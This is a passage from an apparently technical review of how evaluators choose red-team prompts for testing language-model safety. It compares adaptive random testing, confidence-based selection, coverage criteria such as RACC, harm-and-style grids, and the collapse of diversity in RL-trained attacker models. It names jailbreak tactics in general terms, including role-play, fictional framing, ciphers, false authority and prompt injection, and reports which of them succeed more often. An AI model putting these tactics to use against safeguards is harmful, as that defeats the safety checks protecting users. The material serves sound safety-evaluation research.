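The hypothesis is plausible for the tasks with the largest gains, where a longer prompt means more directions to follow, more objects to count or more brackets to match. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) reports that prompt length alone predicts better than chance whether a model's first attempt at a programming task will pass its tests.

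Compression distance is also sensitive to length. Suppose a text that compresses to 20 units contains all of a shorter text that compresses to 5. Together they compress to 20 units, so their distance is (20 − 5) / 20 = 0.75, even though the shorter text adds nothing. Feldt and colleagues found that test set diameter, the other method with a significant gain, strongly favours long inputs. Cosine distance largely removes the effect of length, and neither of the methods that used it had a significant gain.

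But length probably isn't the whole explanation. NCD did much worse than random order on the puzzles about putting three objects in order, so either the longer puzzles were easier or something else mattered more than length.

*Evaluating More with Less* (Asgari, Olsthoorn and colleagues, 2026) compared length and diversity directly on AI agents, which carry out tasks such as repairing software or using websites. It used published results for 12 to 101 agents on each of ten benchmarks, including agents built on GPT-5.2 Codex and Claude Opus 4.6. Its version of ART measured distance between embeddings of the task descriptions. The table shows, for four of the benchmarks, the median number of failures found by running 20% of the tasks.

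| Method | SWE-bench Verified (100 tasks run) | USACO (62) | SWE-Bench Pro (122) | Online-Mind2Web (48) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 27.4 | 37.2 | 88.6 | 30.3 |
| ART with embeddings | 27.4 | 36.9 | 87.3 | 31.7 |
| Diversity of words | 22.7 | 30.8 | 83.0 | 26.0 |
| Longest first | 34.0 | 39.0 | 106.5 | 41.0 |
| Judged difficulty, several factors | 53.0 | 53.0 | 109.0 | 44.0 |

ART found about as many failures as random selection, and choosing tasks with varied vocabulary usually found fewer. Running the longest tasks first did significantly better than random selection across the ten benchmarks. The best method used another language model to rate several aspects of each task's difficulty, such as how much reasoning it required, and ran the hardest tasks first.

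These results support the view that selecting prompts for length and difficulty can find failures that selecting for diversity alone misses. They don't test NCD, so they cannot show that length caused its gains on the 46 tasks. It is also unclear what would count as difficulty for a red-team prompt. A request for a complicated chemical procedure is hard to answer well, but that does not make the model more likely to comply. A closer equivalent would be to use another model to estimate which attacks are most likely to succeed. This could find more failures, but the evaluator might also end up running the same familiar attack repeatedly.

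### Selection time is no longer the problem

The old complaint about ART was that calculating distances took longer than running more tests. Yoon and colleagues measured how long it took to select 500 of 1,000 news texts averaging 257 characters.

| Method | Time to select 500 inputs |
|---|---|
| ART with 2-grams | 9 seconds |
| ART with embeddings | 44 seconds |
| ART with NCD, selective reference set | 47 seconds |
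| ART with NCD, full reference set | 67 seconds |
| Test set diameter | 1,648 seconds |

The comparison favors the first two methods because they ran in parallel on a graphics processor, while NCD ran one calculation at a time. Even so, ART with NCD needed only 0.13 seconds to select each input. A language model usually takes longer than that to produce a long response, and a person takes far longer to judge it.

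If each step compared ten candidates, each distance calculation took about 50 microseconds. By Arcuri and Briand's formula, at a failure rate of 4%, a test must take longer than about 58 distance calculations, or 3 milliseconds here. Almost any call to a language model takes longer than that. Choosing a suite of 100 prompts would take about 3 seconds.

This answers the objection about computing time, but not the objection that the benefit is small. Selecting prompts quickly is worthwhile only if the selected prompts are better. The formula is based on the assumption that ART halves the number of tests needed, but the gain on the 46 tasks was much smaller.

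The prompts that a method selects can also cost more to run. On SWE-bench Verified, Asgari and colleagues found that 100 tasks chosen for judged difficulty cost $80 to run, compared with $45 for 100 random tasks. Rating the difficulty of all 500 tasks cost another $8. For a single agent, the total comes to about $1.66 per failure found, compared with $1.64 for random selection. Choosing tasks by difficulty saves money only when the evaluator reuses the ratings for several agents or pays people to review each result. In safety testing, the review is often the expensive part, so finding more failures per prompt may still save money.

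### Running the inputs the model is unsure about

Uncertainty predicted failures better than coverage did on image classifiers, and it also works to some extent on language models. In *Evaluation and Improvement of Test Selection for Large Language Models*, Quan, Wen and colleagues compared nine ways of selecting tests, including random choice, on four classification tasks. Two involved computer code, and the other two were judging the sentiment of film reviews and sorting news articles. They tested DeepSeek-Coder, Llama 3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Language models normally produce words rather than a clear probability for each possible answer, so the researchers asked each model to write down how likely each answer was.

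The simplest methods did best. One of them, Margin, starts with the inputs that have the smallest gap between the probabilities of the model's two most likely answers. If a model gives its top two categories probabilities of 0.45 and 0.40, the gap is 0.05, and Margin runs that input early.

The researchers divided the number of failures each method found by the most it could have found with the same budget. Margin averaged 0.73 and random selection 0.57 over budgets from 10% to 90% of the pool. The gap was largest for Llama 3 on film reviews, where Margin scored 0.94 and random selection 0.54. For DeepSeek-Coder on sorting programming problems, the two methods scored almost the same.

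The main weakness was the models' confidence scores. DeepSeek-Coder was 95% confident on average when deciding whether two pieces of code did the same thing, but only 69% of its answers were correct. On the same task, GPT-3.5's confidence scores fell into four narrow ranges, which left many inputs tied.

Quan and colleagues tried to fix this with MuCS, which makes ten slightly altered copies of each prompt, for example by deleting or swapping words, and averages the model's confidence over them. Averaging raised the score of a method based on the top probability from 0.70 to 0.76, but left Margin at 0.73. It also takes ten calls to the model for each candidate prompt.

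*Test Case Selection for Deep Neural Networks* (Asgari, Olsthoorn and Panichella, 2026) studied 17 fine-tuned models that classify code and likewise found that uncertainty helped reveal failures early, though the results varied widely between tasks and models. Neither study included ART, so neither directly compares confidence with diversity.

Confidence-based selection would be hard to use for safety prompts. With MuCS, a pool of 1,000 prompts would need 10,000 calls before the evaluator could choose the first prompt to judge. Swapping words could also break an attack that depends on a cipher or exact phrasing. The method also needs a short list of possible answers, which a harmful request does not have. ART avoids these problems because it needs only the text of the prompts.

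### Using diversity to learn where failures are

Diversity may be more useful for deciding which responses to label first than for choosing the whole suite. *Clotho* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that learns from a small set of labelled inputs and then ranks the rest by how likely they are to fail. It uses a model's hidden states at the end of the prompt, before the model produces any output.

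The method, also called Clotho, fits a statistical model to the hidden states of inputs that passed and treats inputs with unusual hidden states as likely failures. It chooses half the inputs to label with ART's rule, which picks inputs farthest from the rest, and half from areas where the statistical model's grouping is uncertain. Clotho predicted failures better with this mixture than with random inputs, and slightly better than with ART's rule alone.

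The researchers tested Clotho on eight tasks, such as correcting spelling and repairing damaged data files. After labelling 500 inputs per task, they used hidden states from three small open models to rank inputs for GPT-4o mini, Claude Haiku and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The first 100 ranked inputs included 42.5 failures on average, compared with 18.7 in random order.

This gain is far larger than ART's on the 46 tasks, and it suggests that an outside tester can sometimes use an open model to find weaknesses in a closed one. But when the researchers used Mistral 7B to rank the damaged files for GPT-4o mini, the first 500 inputs contained about 8 failures, while in random order they would have contained 15.

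The gain also depends on the labels. In the running example, the evaluator can judge only 100 responses, too few to produce 500 labels. A smaller set may be nearly as informative, since the average correlation between Clotho's predictions and the open models' actual pass rates was about 0.33 with 100 labels and 0.37 with 500. But an evaluator who used all 100 judgments for labels would have none left for the prompts that Clotho recommended. The method makes more sense for someone who tests successive versions of a model and can reuse results from earlier rounds.

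## Do coverage criteria work on language models, and can they be built around safety?

Neuron-level coverage criteria can be applied to language models, but they mostly favor prompts that differ from the rest of the suite, even harmless ones. Newer criteria use only the parts of a model's internal activity that vary among harmful requests. They are much better at filtering out harmless prompts, and in one experiment they placed successful attacks earlier in the test order. But the researchers compared them only with neuron-level criteria, which in one task probably did worse than random order.

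### Why only five neuron-level criteria remain practical

Most coverage criteria for image classifiers need too much data or computation for a large language model. K-multisection coverage and the two boundary criteria need the range of every neuron's activations over the training data, and surprise coverage needs whole activation patterns from the same data. A language model's training data is far too large to process again just for testing. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Effectiveness of Coverage Criteria for Large Language Models*, needed 5.2 terabytes to store the hidden states for only 8,000 queries. They also ruled out two criteria that trace causes or decision paths through a network, one of which took hundreds of times longer than neuron coverage.

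That left five criteria. Neuron coverage and top-k coverage work as they do on images. Top-k patterns counts the different combinations of most active neurons that a suite produces. TensorFuzz coverage groups similar activation patterns and counts the groups. Neural coverage measures how activations vary across the suite. It works without training data, though Zhou and colleagues would have preferred to initialize it with that data.

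The list depends on how much data a tester requires. In *Antidote or Placebo?*, Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) ran k-multisection and both boundary criteria on a Llama model with 7 billion parameters. They took the activation ranges from the training data for a single task, such as 25,000 film reviews, instead of from all of the model's training data. A safety evaluator could similarly take the ranges from a sample of ordinary prompts, but an activation outside them would then only mean that a prompt was unusual compared with that sample.

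### Adding paraphrases or attacks to ordinary queries

Zhou and colleagues wanted a criterion under which coverage rises when attacks are added to a test set, but not when redundant tests are added. They started with 1,500 ordinary queries and added 500 paraphrases of them, 500 plain harmful requests, or 500 attacks, which put harmful requests inside templates meant to get past a model's safety training. They tested four models, two of them without safety training, ranging from 125 million to 27 billion parameters.

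The table shows the average increase in attention-layer coverage across the four models. Attention layers combine information from different words in the prompt.

| Criterion | 500 paraphrases added | 500 plain harmful requests added | 500 attacks added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage | 3.16% | 6.2% | 15.23% |
| Top-k coverage | 7.50% | 11.3% | 17.37% |
| Top-k patterns | 33.02% | 24.6% | 32.99% |
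| TensorFuzz coverage | 24.09% | 23.3% | 45.88% |
| Neural coverage | 2.77% | 1.7% | 44.03% |

The top-k patterns criterion is useless here because nearly every query produced its own pattern. The first 1,500 queries gave about 1,500 patterns, and 500 more of almost any kind added a third. Plain harmful requests added less, probably because some of them were repeats. Neural coverage separated attacks from paraphrases well on average, but attacks increased it by only 5% on Llama 2 and by 109% on the smallest model. Zhou and colleagues preferred neuron coverage and top-k coverage, which were more stable.

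Neuron coverage worked much less well in the other main type of layer, which processes each position in the text separately. There, coverage rose by 0.9% with paraphrases, 2.4% with plain harmful requests and 3.0% with attacks, so it hardly distinguished an attack from a request that the model would refuse.

The larger increase in the attention layers doesn't show that neuron coverage detects danger, because attacks differ from ordinary queries in many other ways, including their length and odd instructions. Five hundred harmless prompts in equally strange templates would have been a useful control, but the study included none.

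Some of its other suites help separate these explanations. Zhou and colleagues also replaced 500 of the ordinary queries instead of adding to them, keeping the suite at 1,500. Neuron coverage in the attention layers rose by 10.7% on average when the replacements were attacks, but fell by 0.1% when they were plain harmful requests. The plain harmful requests therefore added about as much coverage as the ordinary queries they replaced, so most of the increase from the attacks must have come from their templates. Repeats among the plain requests may have lowered their figure slightly.

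Results from models without safety training support the same conclusion. Adding attacks increased neuron coverage most in Pythia-12B, by 24%, although the model had no learned refusals for an attack to bypass. Zhou and colleagues suggest that unusual templates and instructions may explain the result in such models.

They also tried using coverage to select tests. A simple threshold on the increase in coverage separated attacks from paraphrases of ordinary queries with 84–91% accuracy, depending on the model. Separating the two is of little use when choosing prompts from a red-team pool, where every prompt is an attack.

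In a small but more relevant experiment, GPT-4 rewrote five attacks over five rounds, producing ten new versions of each per round. One method carried forward the version that raised coverage most, and the other picked a version at random. In the final round, 32 attacks succeeded with the coverage method and 12 with random choice. This is one of the few direct comparisons of coverage with random choice on safety prompts, but it used only one model and five starting attacks. It also did not test carrying forward the version least like earlier ones, which might have worked just as well.

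### Coverage of safety concepts

*RACC* argues that most of a language model's neurons are unrelated to safety, so its method, also called RACC, instead measures coverage along a few directions in the hidden states.

The evaluator first collects a calibration set of harmful prompts, 100 in the main experiments, spread evenly over the categories of harm. The evaluator runs each prompt through the model and records the model's hidden state in the middle layers. Principal component analysis finds the directions along which these hidden states vary most. RACC keeps the top 64 directions and treats each as a safety concept.

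For any new prompt x, the activation of concept j is

fⱼ(x) = vⱼ · (h(x) − μ)

where h(x) is the prompt's hidden state, μ is the average hidden state of the calibration prompts and vⱼ is the direction for concept j. The activation is high if the prompt lies far from the average in that direction.

RACC has six criteria. Three treat concepts separately. Safety feature coverage is the counterpart of neuron coverage. For a suite T, n concepts and a threshold ε,

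SFC = (number of concepts j with fⱼ(x) > ε for at least one x in T) / n

Top-k feature coverage counts the concepts that are among the two most active for at least one prompt. Feature intensity coverage divides each concept's range into ten sections and counts the sections that the suite reaches, as k-multisection coverage does for neurons.

The other three criteria look at combinations. Pairwise concept coverage counts pairs of concepts that the same prompt activates:

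PCC = (number of pairs i, j with fᵢ(x) > ε and fⱼ(x) > ε for at least one x in T) / (n(n − 1) / 2)

Suppose there are three concepts: deception, violence and self-harm. One prompt activates deception and violence, and another activates only self-harm. Safety feature coverage is already 100%, but pairwise coverage is one in three. A third prompt that activates both violence and self-harm would raise pairwise coverage to two in three without changing safety feature coverage.

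Semantic cluster coverage sorts the calibration prompts into 32 groups and counts how many groups the new suite's prompts fall into. Cluster boundary coverage counts the groups that contain at least one prompt far from the group's centre, on the theory that successful attacks often fall between familiar kinds of request.

The concepts are less specific to safety than their name suggests. All the calibration prompts are harmful, so the directions describe how harmful prompts differ from each other, not what separates prompts the model refuses from those it answers. The researchers examined five of the leading directions and found that all were topics: deception, workplace harassment, sexual content, weapons and self-harm. The five faults in the running example are ways of asking, such as fictional framing or a cipher. RACC would capture them only if the calibration prompts also used different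 ways of asking.

The later directions may not mean much. A set of 100 prompts can define at most 99 directions, and RACC keeps 64 of them, so some probably reflect quirks of a few prompts.

### Adding benign prompts to harmful ones

The main experiment tested three open models with 7 billion parameters (Vicuna, Llama 2 and Qwen 2.5) on two sets of harmful prompts. SorryBench has more than 400 prompts in 44 categories, and the toxic part of ORBench has thousands in ten. The researchers started with a suite of plain harmful requests and added prompts of one kind at a time. They averaged the percentage changes across the six RACC criteria and, separately, across the five neuron-level criteria.

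| Prompts added | RACC, SorryBench | Neuron-level, SorryBench | RACC, ORBench | Neuron-level, ORBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More harmful requests | 5.82% | 8.75% | 11.02% | 7.90% |
| Paraphrases | 1.74% | 7.77% | 6.74% | 21.65% |
| Benign instructions | 0.76% | 21.56% | 2.68% | 43.26% |
| Successful attacks | 7.67% | 9.60% | 17.89% | 12.89% |

Adding benign instructions hardly changed RACC but raised the neuron-level average more than anything else did. An evaluator who relied on that average would have concluded that benign instructions were the best addition to a safety suite.

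Neuron-level scores clearly rose overall, but the size of the average increase, 43.26%, means little because it is partly an artefact of averaging percentages. Most of it came from scores that started very low. On ORBench, the original suites produced only about five top-k patterns on average, so four or five more counted as an 84% increase. Neuron coverage started at about 99% or more and barely changed.

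RACC's advantage needs a similar qualification. Any larger test suite tends to cover more, so adding successful attacks should be compared with adding the same number of harmful requests. On ORBench, the attacks increased coverage by 17.89% and the extra requests by 11.02%, a substantial difference. On SorryBench, the increases were 7.67% and 5.82%, and on Vicuna alone there was no difference.

RACC did worse in a separate check of its settings, also on Vicuna. On both benchmarks, with the default settings, extra harmful requests raised five of the six criteria more than successful attacks did. The experiments therefore give much stronger evidence that RACC ignores benign prompts than that it recognises attacks that work.

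RACC scores did rise with the range of topics in a suite. Among suites of 100 harmful prompts, those with five categories of harm scored 21% higher on average than those with two, and those with ten scored 52% higher than those with two. In the same comparisons, the neuron-level average fell by 4% and rose by 1%. An embedding distance might also have detected the wider range of topics from the text alone, but the researchers did not try one.

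### Was the neuron-level baseline worse than random order?

The researchers next used coverage to decide which prompts to run first. In one task, half of the prompts in each pool were harmful, which counted as valid, and the rest were paraphrases and benign instructions. They split the pool into batches and ranked them by how much coverage each would add to a fixed suite. In another task, 70% of the pool were failed attacks and the rest were successful ones.

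They scored each order by the area under a curve that shows how quickly it reaches the prompts worth running. Even a perfect order could score at most 0.75 at finding valid prompts and 0.85 at finding successful attacks, because it has to work through them in batches. Random order should score about 0.5, because on average it finds half of them by the halfway point. The researchers didn't run random order, so the last column is calculated.

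| Task | RACC | Neuron-level | Random, expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find valid prompts, SorryBench | 0.646 | 0.340 | 0.5 |
| Find valid prompts, ORBench | 0.613 | 0.403 | 0.5 |
| Find successful attacks, SorryBench | 0.663 | 0.561 | 0.5 |

The neuron-level criteria did much worse than random order at finding valid prompts. Halfway through the SorryBench pools, only about 25% of the prompts they had selected were valid. Running the same batches in reverse order would have scored 0.660 on SorryBench and 0.597 on ORBench, about as well as RACC. The neuron-level scores were therefore very informative about which prompts were valid, but they tended to rank invalid prompts ahead of valid ones.

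This makes RACC's lead look larger than it is. On SorryBench, RACC beat the neuron-level criteria by 0.31, but it beat random order by about 0.15, where the largest possible lead was 0.25. A person or a small classifier could also easily identify most of the benign instructions from their text and remove them, without access to the target model.

Finding successful attacks is closer to the evaluator's real problem. The neuron-level criteria did this slightly better than expected from random order, and RACC did better still. By the halfway point, RACC had selected about 110 successful attacks on average, compared with 89 for the neuron-level criteria. The gain varied between models. On Llama 2, the three RACC criteria based on single concepts scored 0.705, but the three based on combinations scored 0.590, barely above the neuron-level 0.568.

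RACC also covered more categories of harm in the first half of the order, 37 of the 44 compared with 33. A random order could cover anywhere from 33 to slightly more than 37, depending on how many batches each category had, because every batch held prompts from one category. With two batches per category, a random half of the batches would include about 33 categories, and with three it would include almost 39.

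### Does neuron coverage simply reward novelty?

Zhou and colleagues found that attacks raised neuron coverage, while *RACC* reports that benign prompts did. These results are consistent if coverage rises whenever a prompt differs from those already in the suite. Zhou and colleagues added attacks to ordinary queries, and the later *RACC* experiments added ordinary instructions to harmful requests, so the added prompts were the unusual ones in both studies. Only the directions of the results can be compared, because the studies apparently calculated some criteria differently: one found about 1,500 top-k patterns on Llama 2 and the other fewer than 100.

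Ren and colleagues came closest to testing this explanation directly. They took 5,000 texts that a model handled correctly and made two altered versions of each, both new to the suite. One had a small change that didn't affect the model's answer, and the other had a similar change that made the answer wrong, such as spelling "medicine" as "medicwne".

On average, the error-causing texts added only 0.32% more coverage than the harmless alterations, a much smaller difference than we would expect if coverage detected errors. On Llama and similar models, for example, harmless alterations raised neuron boundary coverage by 21.6 percentage points and error-causing ones by 22.1. Many of these differences were statistically significant, so the scores contain a little information about errors, but not enough to help much in choosing tests.

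The same study found that coverage usually fell when a suite became repetitive. The researchers kept a small part of a suite and replaced the rest with slightly altered copies of that part. On BERT, a small language model, boundary coverage was 50% for the original suite and 32% for the repetitive one of the same size. Across all models and criteria, coverage ranked the suites correctly by diversity in 44 of 56 cases.

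The experiment on images by Aghababaeyan and colleagues, where diverse suites rarely had higher coverage, compared random suites with each other. Ren and colleagues instead compared a full set of texts with many copies of a few, which may explain why the results seem to conflict. Apparently, coverage can detect gross repetition but can't rank ordinary suites.

Some of the evidence also counts against using neuron coverage as a general measure of novelty. In the *RACC* experiments, suites with ten topics scored no higher on the neuron-level criteria than suites with two. In the earlier study, plain harmful requests added no more coverage than ordinary queries. Both results suggest the criteria are more sensitive to a prompt's form than to its subject. Embedding-based distances tend to be more sensitive to the subject.

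Picking prompts for their unusual form could still be useful in the running example, where several faults depend on how the user asks. A neuron criterion might pick the prompts in cipher or in a rarely used language early, but it would probably pick garbled prompts early too, as adaptive random testing does with outliers. If the criterion only adds another measure of difference, the evaluator gives up black-box testing for little benefit.

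Coverage can beat Chen and Merkel's limit on savings only if it helps locate failures. Ren and colleagues' result suggests that counts of neurons help very little. They also used coverage to guide the generation of new adversarial texts, which increased the number of such texts by less than 5%. This is far smaller than the advantage in Zhou and colleagues' attack-writing experiment, though the tasks and the methods of generating texts were different.

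### What RACC needs, and what nobody has compared it with

RACC needs access to the model's hidden states, so an outside tester usually can't use it. Otherwise it takes only modest compute, because the model has to read each candidate prompt but not answer it. Zhou and colleagues similarly found that coverage separated attacks from paraphrases best at the last word of the query, before the model wrote anything.

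The evidence comes from small, old models, all with 7 billion parameters except one with 13 billion. On the larger model, benign prompts again raised the neuron-level average far more than they raised RACC (29.35% against 0.14% on SorryBench). But on ORBench, successful attacks raised RACC hardly more than extra harmful requests did (5.14% against 5.04%). The experiments don't show how the method would work on a current frontier model, whose safety training and hidden states may be quite different.

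The results also depend on the calibration set. When the tested suite came from categories of harm that were missing from that set, the RACC score fell by 25% on average, even though the suite was just as large and had as many categories. The researchers present this as evidence that RACC measures the concepts it was meant to. It also means that if an evaluator leaves a category out of the calibration set, the score will undervalue tests of that category. With only ten calibration prompts, extra harmful requests raised coverage more than successful attacks did, but 20 prompts were enough to reverse this on Vicuna.

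The harmful prompts in each test came from the same benchmark as the calibration set, while the benign ones came from Alpaca, a collection of general instructions. So RACC may partly have learned the benchmark's style rather than what makes a prompt harmful. A harder test would use benign prompts that resemble harmful ones, such as questions about how poisons work.

There are signs that RACC would struggle with such prompts. The researchers looked for the prompt in the ORBench suite that increased each criterion's coverage the most. For pairwise coverage, it was a question about how the model protects users' data from hackers. That question activated 24 concepts and so covered 276 of the 2,016 possible pairs (14%). For boundary coverage, it was a harmless question about sex. Both criteria can therefore favour unusual prompts that would never reveal a failure.

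Fixed thresholds also made the criteria too easy to satisfy on Qwen 2.5. The original suite already scored 99–100% on safety feature coverage and 100% on pairwise coverage, so neither criterion could help choose further prompts. The researchers propose setting the thresholds from the calibration data instead, which should reduce this problem.

The most important gap for choosing prompts is the lack of an input-diversity baseline, such as adaptive random testing. That method would probably have done badly at finding valid prompts in the mixed pools, because benign instructions are far from harmful ones in meaning as well as form. It might have done much better at finding successful attacks, where all the prompts were harmful. Without that comparison, RACC's 0.663 shows an advantage over neuron counting and probably over random order, but not over selecting prompts by input diversity.

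### Counting cells in a grid of harms and styles

An evaluator can also define coverage without looking inside the model, by listing the kinds of prompt that a suite should contain. Each kind is a cell in a grid, and coverage is the share of cells with at least one prompt.

In *ASTRAL*, Ugarte, Valle and colleagues (2025) built a grid of 420 cells by combining 14 categories of harm, six writing styles (including slang, role-play and misspellings) and five persuasion techniques (including citing experts or an authority). They had GPT-3.5 write three prompts for each cell, 1,260 in all, and ran them on seven models. For comparison, they drew 1,260 prompts from an existing dataset, 90 from each category of harm.

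On five of the seven models, at least two of the three versions of the method found more than twice as many failures as the existing dataset. The best version found 22% more on Llama 3 and 31% more on Vicuna. Role-play was the most effective style overall, followed by technical language, while the choice of persuasion technique made little difference.

These gains can't be credited to the grid alone. The method also gave GPT-3.5 examples of prompts that had already caused failures, and one version let it search recent news. A fair test of the coverage rule would compare two suites from the same generator, one that fills the grid and one that ignores it, but the study did not include this test. *ASTRAL* describes the value of varied prompts as a conjecture, and *o3-mini vs DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which used the method to compare those two models, still calls it a hypothesis. *Early External Safety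 Testing of OpenAI's o3-mini* (2025) reports that external testers had meanwhile used the grid on o3-mini before its release.

Filling every cell of the grid guarantees little about how many failures the prompts will find. When the researchers gave the generator examples of each style and technique, failures on Mistral rose from 267 to 368. Both prompt sets had three prompts per cell, so their coverage was nominally the same.

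A budget of 100 prompts could fill at most 24% of the 420 cells. For large grids, Ugarte and colleagues suggest pairwise testing, which requires the suite to include every pair of values but not every combination of three. For this grid, 84 prompts are enough. The evaluator takes each of the 84 combinations of harm and style once and rotates through the five persuasion techniques, so that every technique is also paired with every harm and every style. This fits the budget if the pool has a prompt for each chosen cell, but someone must first label all 1,000 prompts.

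A grid also has no cells for tactics that its designers did not think of. Its cells for role-play and citing an authority roughly match two of the five faults in the running example, fictional framing and the false claim of authority. It has no cell for ciphers or for requests broken into innocent-looking steps. It includes uncommon dialects but not other languages, which Ugarte and colleagues suggest as an extension. A suite could therefore reach 100% coverage and miss three of the five faults. Adaptive random testing needs no list of tactics and might pick prompts that use the missing ones because they are unusual.

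For AI agents, the list can come from what the agent can do. *Evaluating Implicit Regulatory Compliance in LLM Tool Invocation via Logic-Guided Synthesis* (2026) counts how many safety-critical functions a set of tests makes an agent use. Tests that a language model wrote without further guidance missed 20% of these functions in a smart-home system. Such a list is easier to complete than a list of tactics because the functions are defined in the software.

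*AutoPI* (2026) uses a stricter definition of coverage for prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material an agent reads. A technique counts as covered only if at least one attack using it succeeds, so running a prompt from each cell is not enough. The score measures how many kinds of weakness the tests have exposed. But evaluators can calculate it only after running the tests, so they can't use it to choose their first prompts, and a low score may mean either that the tests were poor or that the model resisted them.

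Even a complete grid treats the prompts in a cell as interchangeable. If a model refuses most role-play requests about weapons but answers a few, one prompt from that cell will probably miss the failure. The evaluator still needs a rule for choosing among prompts with the same labels, which could be based on a distance between texts.

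## Does the advantage survive when another model writes the prompts?

A diversity rule probably keeps some of its advantage, because models that write red-team prompts tend to repeat themselves. The rule can skip near copies and select rare tactics that a random draw would miss. But it cannot find a tactic that the model never used, and these models can stop using some tactics as they train. No published experiment seems to have run adaptive random testing (ART) on a pool of model-written red-team prompts, so the evidence comes from studies of what these models write and where their attacks succeed.

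### What a generated pool contains

Chen, Leung and Mak tested ART on numerical programs, where they could draw candidates from anywhere in the input space. When a model writes the prompts, the candidates are limited to what that model tends to write, and the kinds of prompts it writes most often make up most of the pool.

A model trained to write successful attacks can end up repeating just a few of them. In *Stable-GFlowNet*, Kwon, Baek and colleagues (2026) trained a small attack model with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning method that rewards success. Of the 1,024 attacks it wrote, 92% succeeded, but when the researchers grouped the successes by meaning, they found only three distinct attacks on average.

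Pools of generated prompts also have gaps. *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* (Wang, Xue et al., 2025) sorted prompts into a grid of 154 cells, one for each combination of 14 categories of harm and 11 attack styles. Prompts from two existing datasets filled 11–13% of the cells, depending on the target model. Rewriting and filtering them with an automated method raised this to 32–37%, which left about two thirds of the grid empty.

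One reason is that rewritten prompts stay close to their originals. Diao, Mou and colleagues (2025), in *AutoRed*, found that several common attack methods produce prompts that overlap heavily in meaning with the requests they start from. Their own method gives the generator a description of a person instead of a starting request, and asks for a harmful prompt from that person's point of view. The resulting prompts occupy a different area on a two-dimensional plot of embeddings, but such plots show distance only roughly, and the different area may have gaps of its own.

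Prompt sets assembled from existing benchmarks also contain redundant prompts. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for evaluating dangerous capabilities, reports that only 162 of its 200 harmful queries are effectively unique. All the redundant queries came from one benchmark, whose 66 questions fell into only 28 groups. The average result is still right, but a confidence interval that treats all 200 queries as independent is about 10% too narrow.

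Some builders of safety benchmarks remove duplicate prompts automatically. *SafetyFlow* (2025) describes a system that produced a set of more than 20,000 prompts, some collected and some generated, in four days. It treated any two prompts with a similarity above 0.75 as duplicates. A threshold that low could also remove useful tests, since prompts that put different requests inside the same long story can have a similarity far above 0.75.

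### A tactic in 10 prompts out of 1,000

Suppose 10 of the 1,000 prompts in a pool use a rare tactic, and the evaluator can run 50. A random suite of 50 prompts misses the tactic about 60% of the time. A random suite of 100 misses it about 35% of the time.

ART can do much better than random selection if its distance measure makes the tactic stand out. With ten candidates per step, it would consider about 490 candidates while choosing 50 prompts. If a prompt with the rare tactic is always the candidate farthest from the prompts already chosen, ART misses the tactic less than 1% of the time. But if the distance mostly reflects topic, prompts with the tactic may not stand out, and ART may do no better than random selection.

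Removing near copies would provide part of the same benefit. Suppose 700 of the 1,000 prompts are near copies of others in the pool, and none of these copies uses the rare tactic. Deleting them leaves 300 prompts, and a random suite of 50 now misses the tactic only 16% of the time. A fair test of ART on a generated pool should therefore compare it with random selection after the evaluator has removed near copies, because a simple filter may account for some of ART's advantage.

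If the generator wrote no prompts that use a particular tactic, no selection rule can add that tactic to the suite. The suite may still look very diverse by every measure computed from the pool of generated prompts, because those measures compare it only with prompts in that pool.

### How training narrows an attack model

Many attack models learn by a method called group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model writes a group of attacks for the same harmful request, and training makes it more likely to write the ones that did better than the group's average. If rᵢ is 1 when attack i succeeds and 0 when it fails, the attack's advantage is

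Aᵢ = (rᵢ − average of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

Suppose 4 of 16 attacks succeed. Each success has an advantage of 1.73 and each failure has one of −0.58, whether the four successes are different from each other or almost identical. If all 16 succeed with the same trick, every advantage is zero, so nothing pushes the model to try another.

*Learning to Attack and Defend* (Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used this method to train an attacker and a defender in alternation. The attacks became effective and also worked on models not used in training, but their variety tended to collapse. Two recent techniques meant to prevent such collapse did not solve the problem.

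*Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026) reproduced the loss and measured it over time. The attacker was a Qwen2.5 model with 14 billion parameters, and the defender was Phi-4-mini. Each of the three runs had 12 rounds, and in each round the attacker was updated twice and the defender once. For each of its updates, the attacker wrote 16 attacks for each of 96 harmful requests from AdvBench. It was rewarded only for success, as judged by a classifier.

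After every update, the attacker wrote eight attacks for each of 26 other AdvBench requests. Tava measured the average embedding distance between attacks on the same request and divided it by the untrained attacker's average. A ratio of 0.75 means that the attacks are a quarter less spread out than before training. The table gives the ratios after rounds 4, 8 and 12.

| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
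| Spread after 4 rounds | 1.08 | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| Spread after 8 rounds | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| Spread after 12 rounds | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| After 12 rounds, matched for length | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| Success of the first attack, untrained | 4% | 0% | 0% |
| Success of the first attack, after 12 rounds | 85% | 58% | 77% |

Spread did not fall steadily. It rose to 1.41 after one update in the first run and to 1.66 after two in the second, while in the third it started near 1 and then fell. In the first run, it also recovered from 0.66 to 0.83 between updates 16 and 18 before falling again. A brief test early in training could therefore have suggested that training made the attacks more varied.

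Because of these swings, when to stop matters. Tava had set a criterion in advance that required the attacker to remain effective and the whole 95% confidence interval for the spread to lie below 0.75. No run met it after rounds 4 or 8. The decision to stop, made partly for budget reasons, came after update 22, when the intervals in all three runs lay below 0.75. All three then met the criterion in the final check. That check used newly written attacks, but 47–74% of them matched texts from the checkpoint just before it, so they provide little independent confirmation.

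All three runs also used the same small set of 26 test requests, one of which had too few valid attacks from the untrained model to count. Some of the 26 may be near duplicates, since AdvBench contains many. Agreement between the runs therefore doesn't show that the result holds for other kinds of harm. Tava had set aside a larger group of requests for a final test but never used it.

Longer attacks explain part of the decline. By the end of training, attacks were 1.2 to 2.1 times as long as before, and the untrained attacker's longer texts were also closer together in embedding space than its shorter ones. Comparing attacks of similar length raised the final ratios to between 0.68 and 0.72, with intervals that lay below 1 but extended above 0.75. The matching is imperfect because nearly all the later attacks in two runs fell into the longest band, which had no upper limit.

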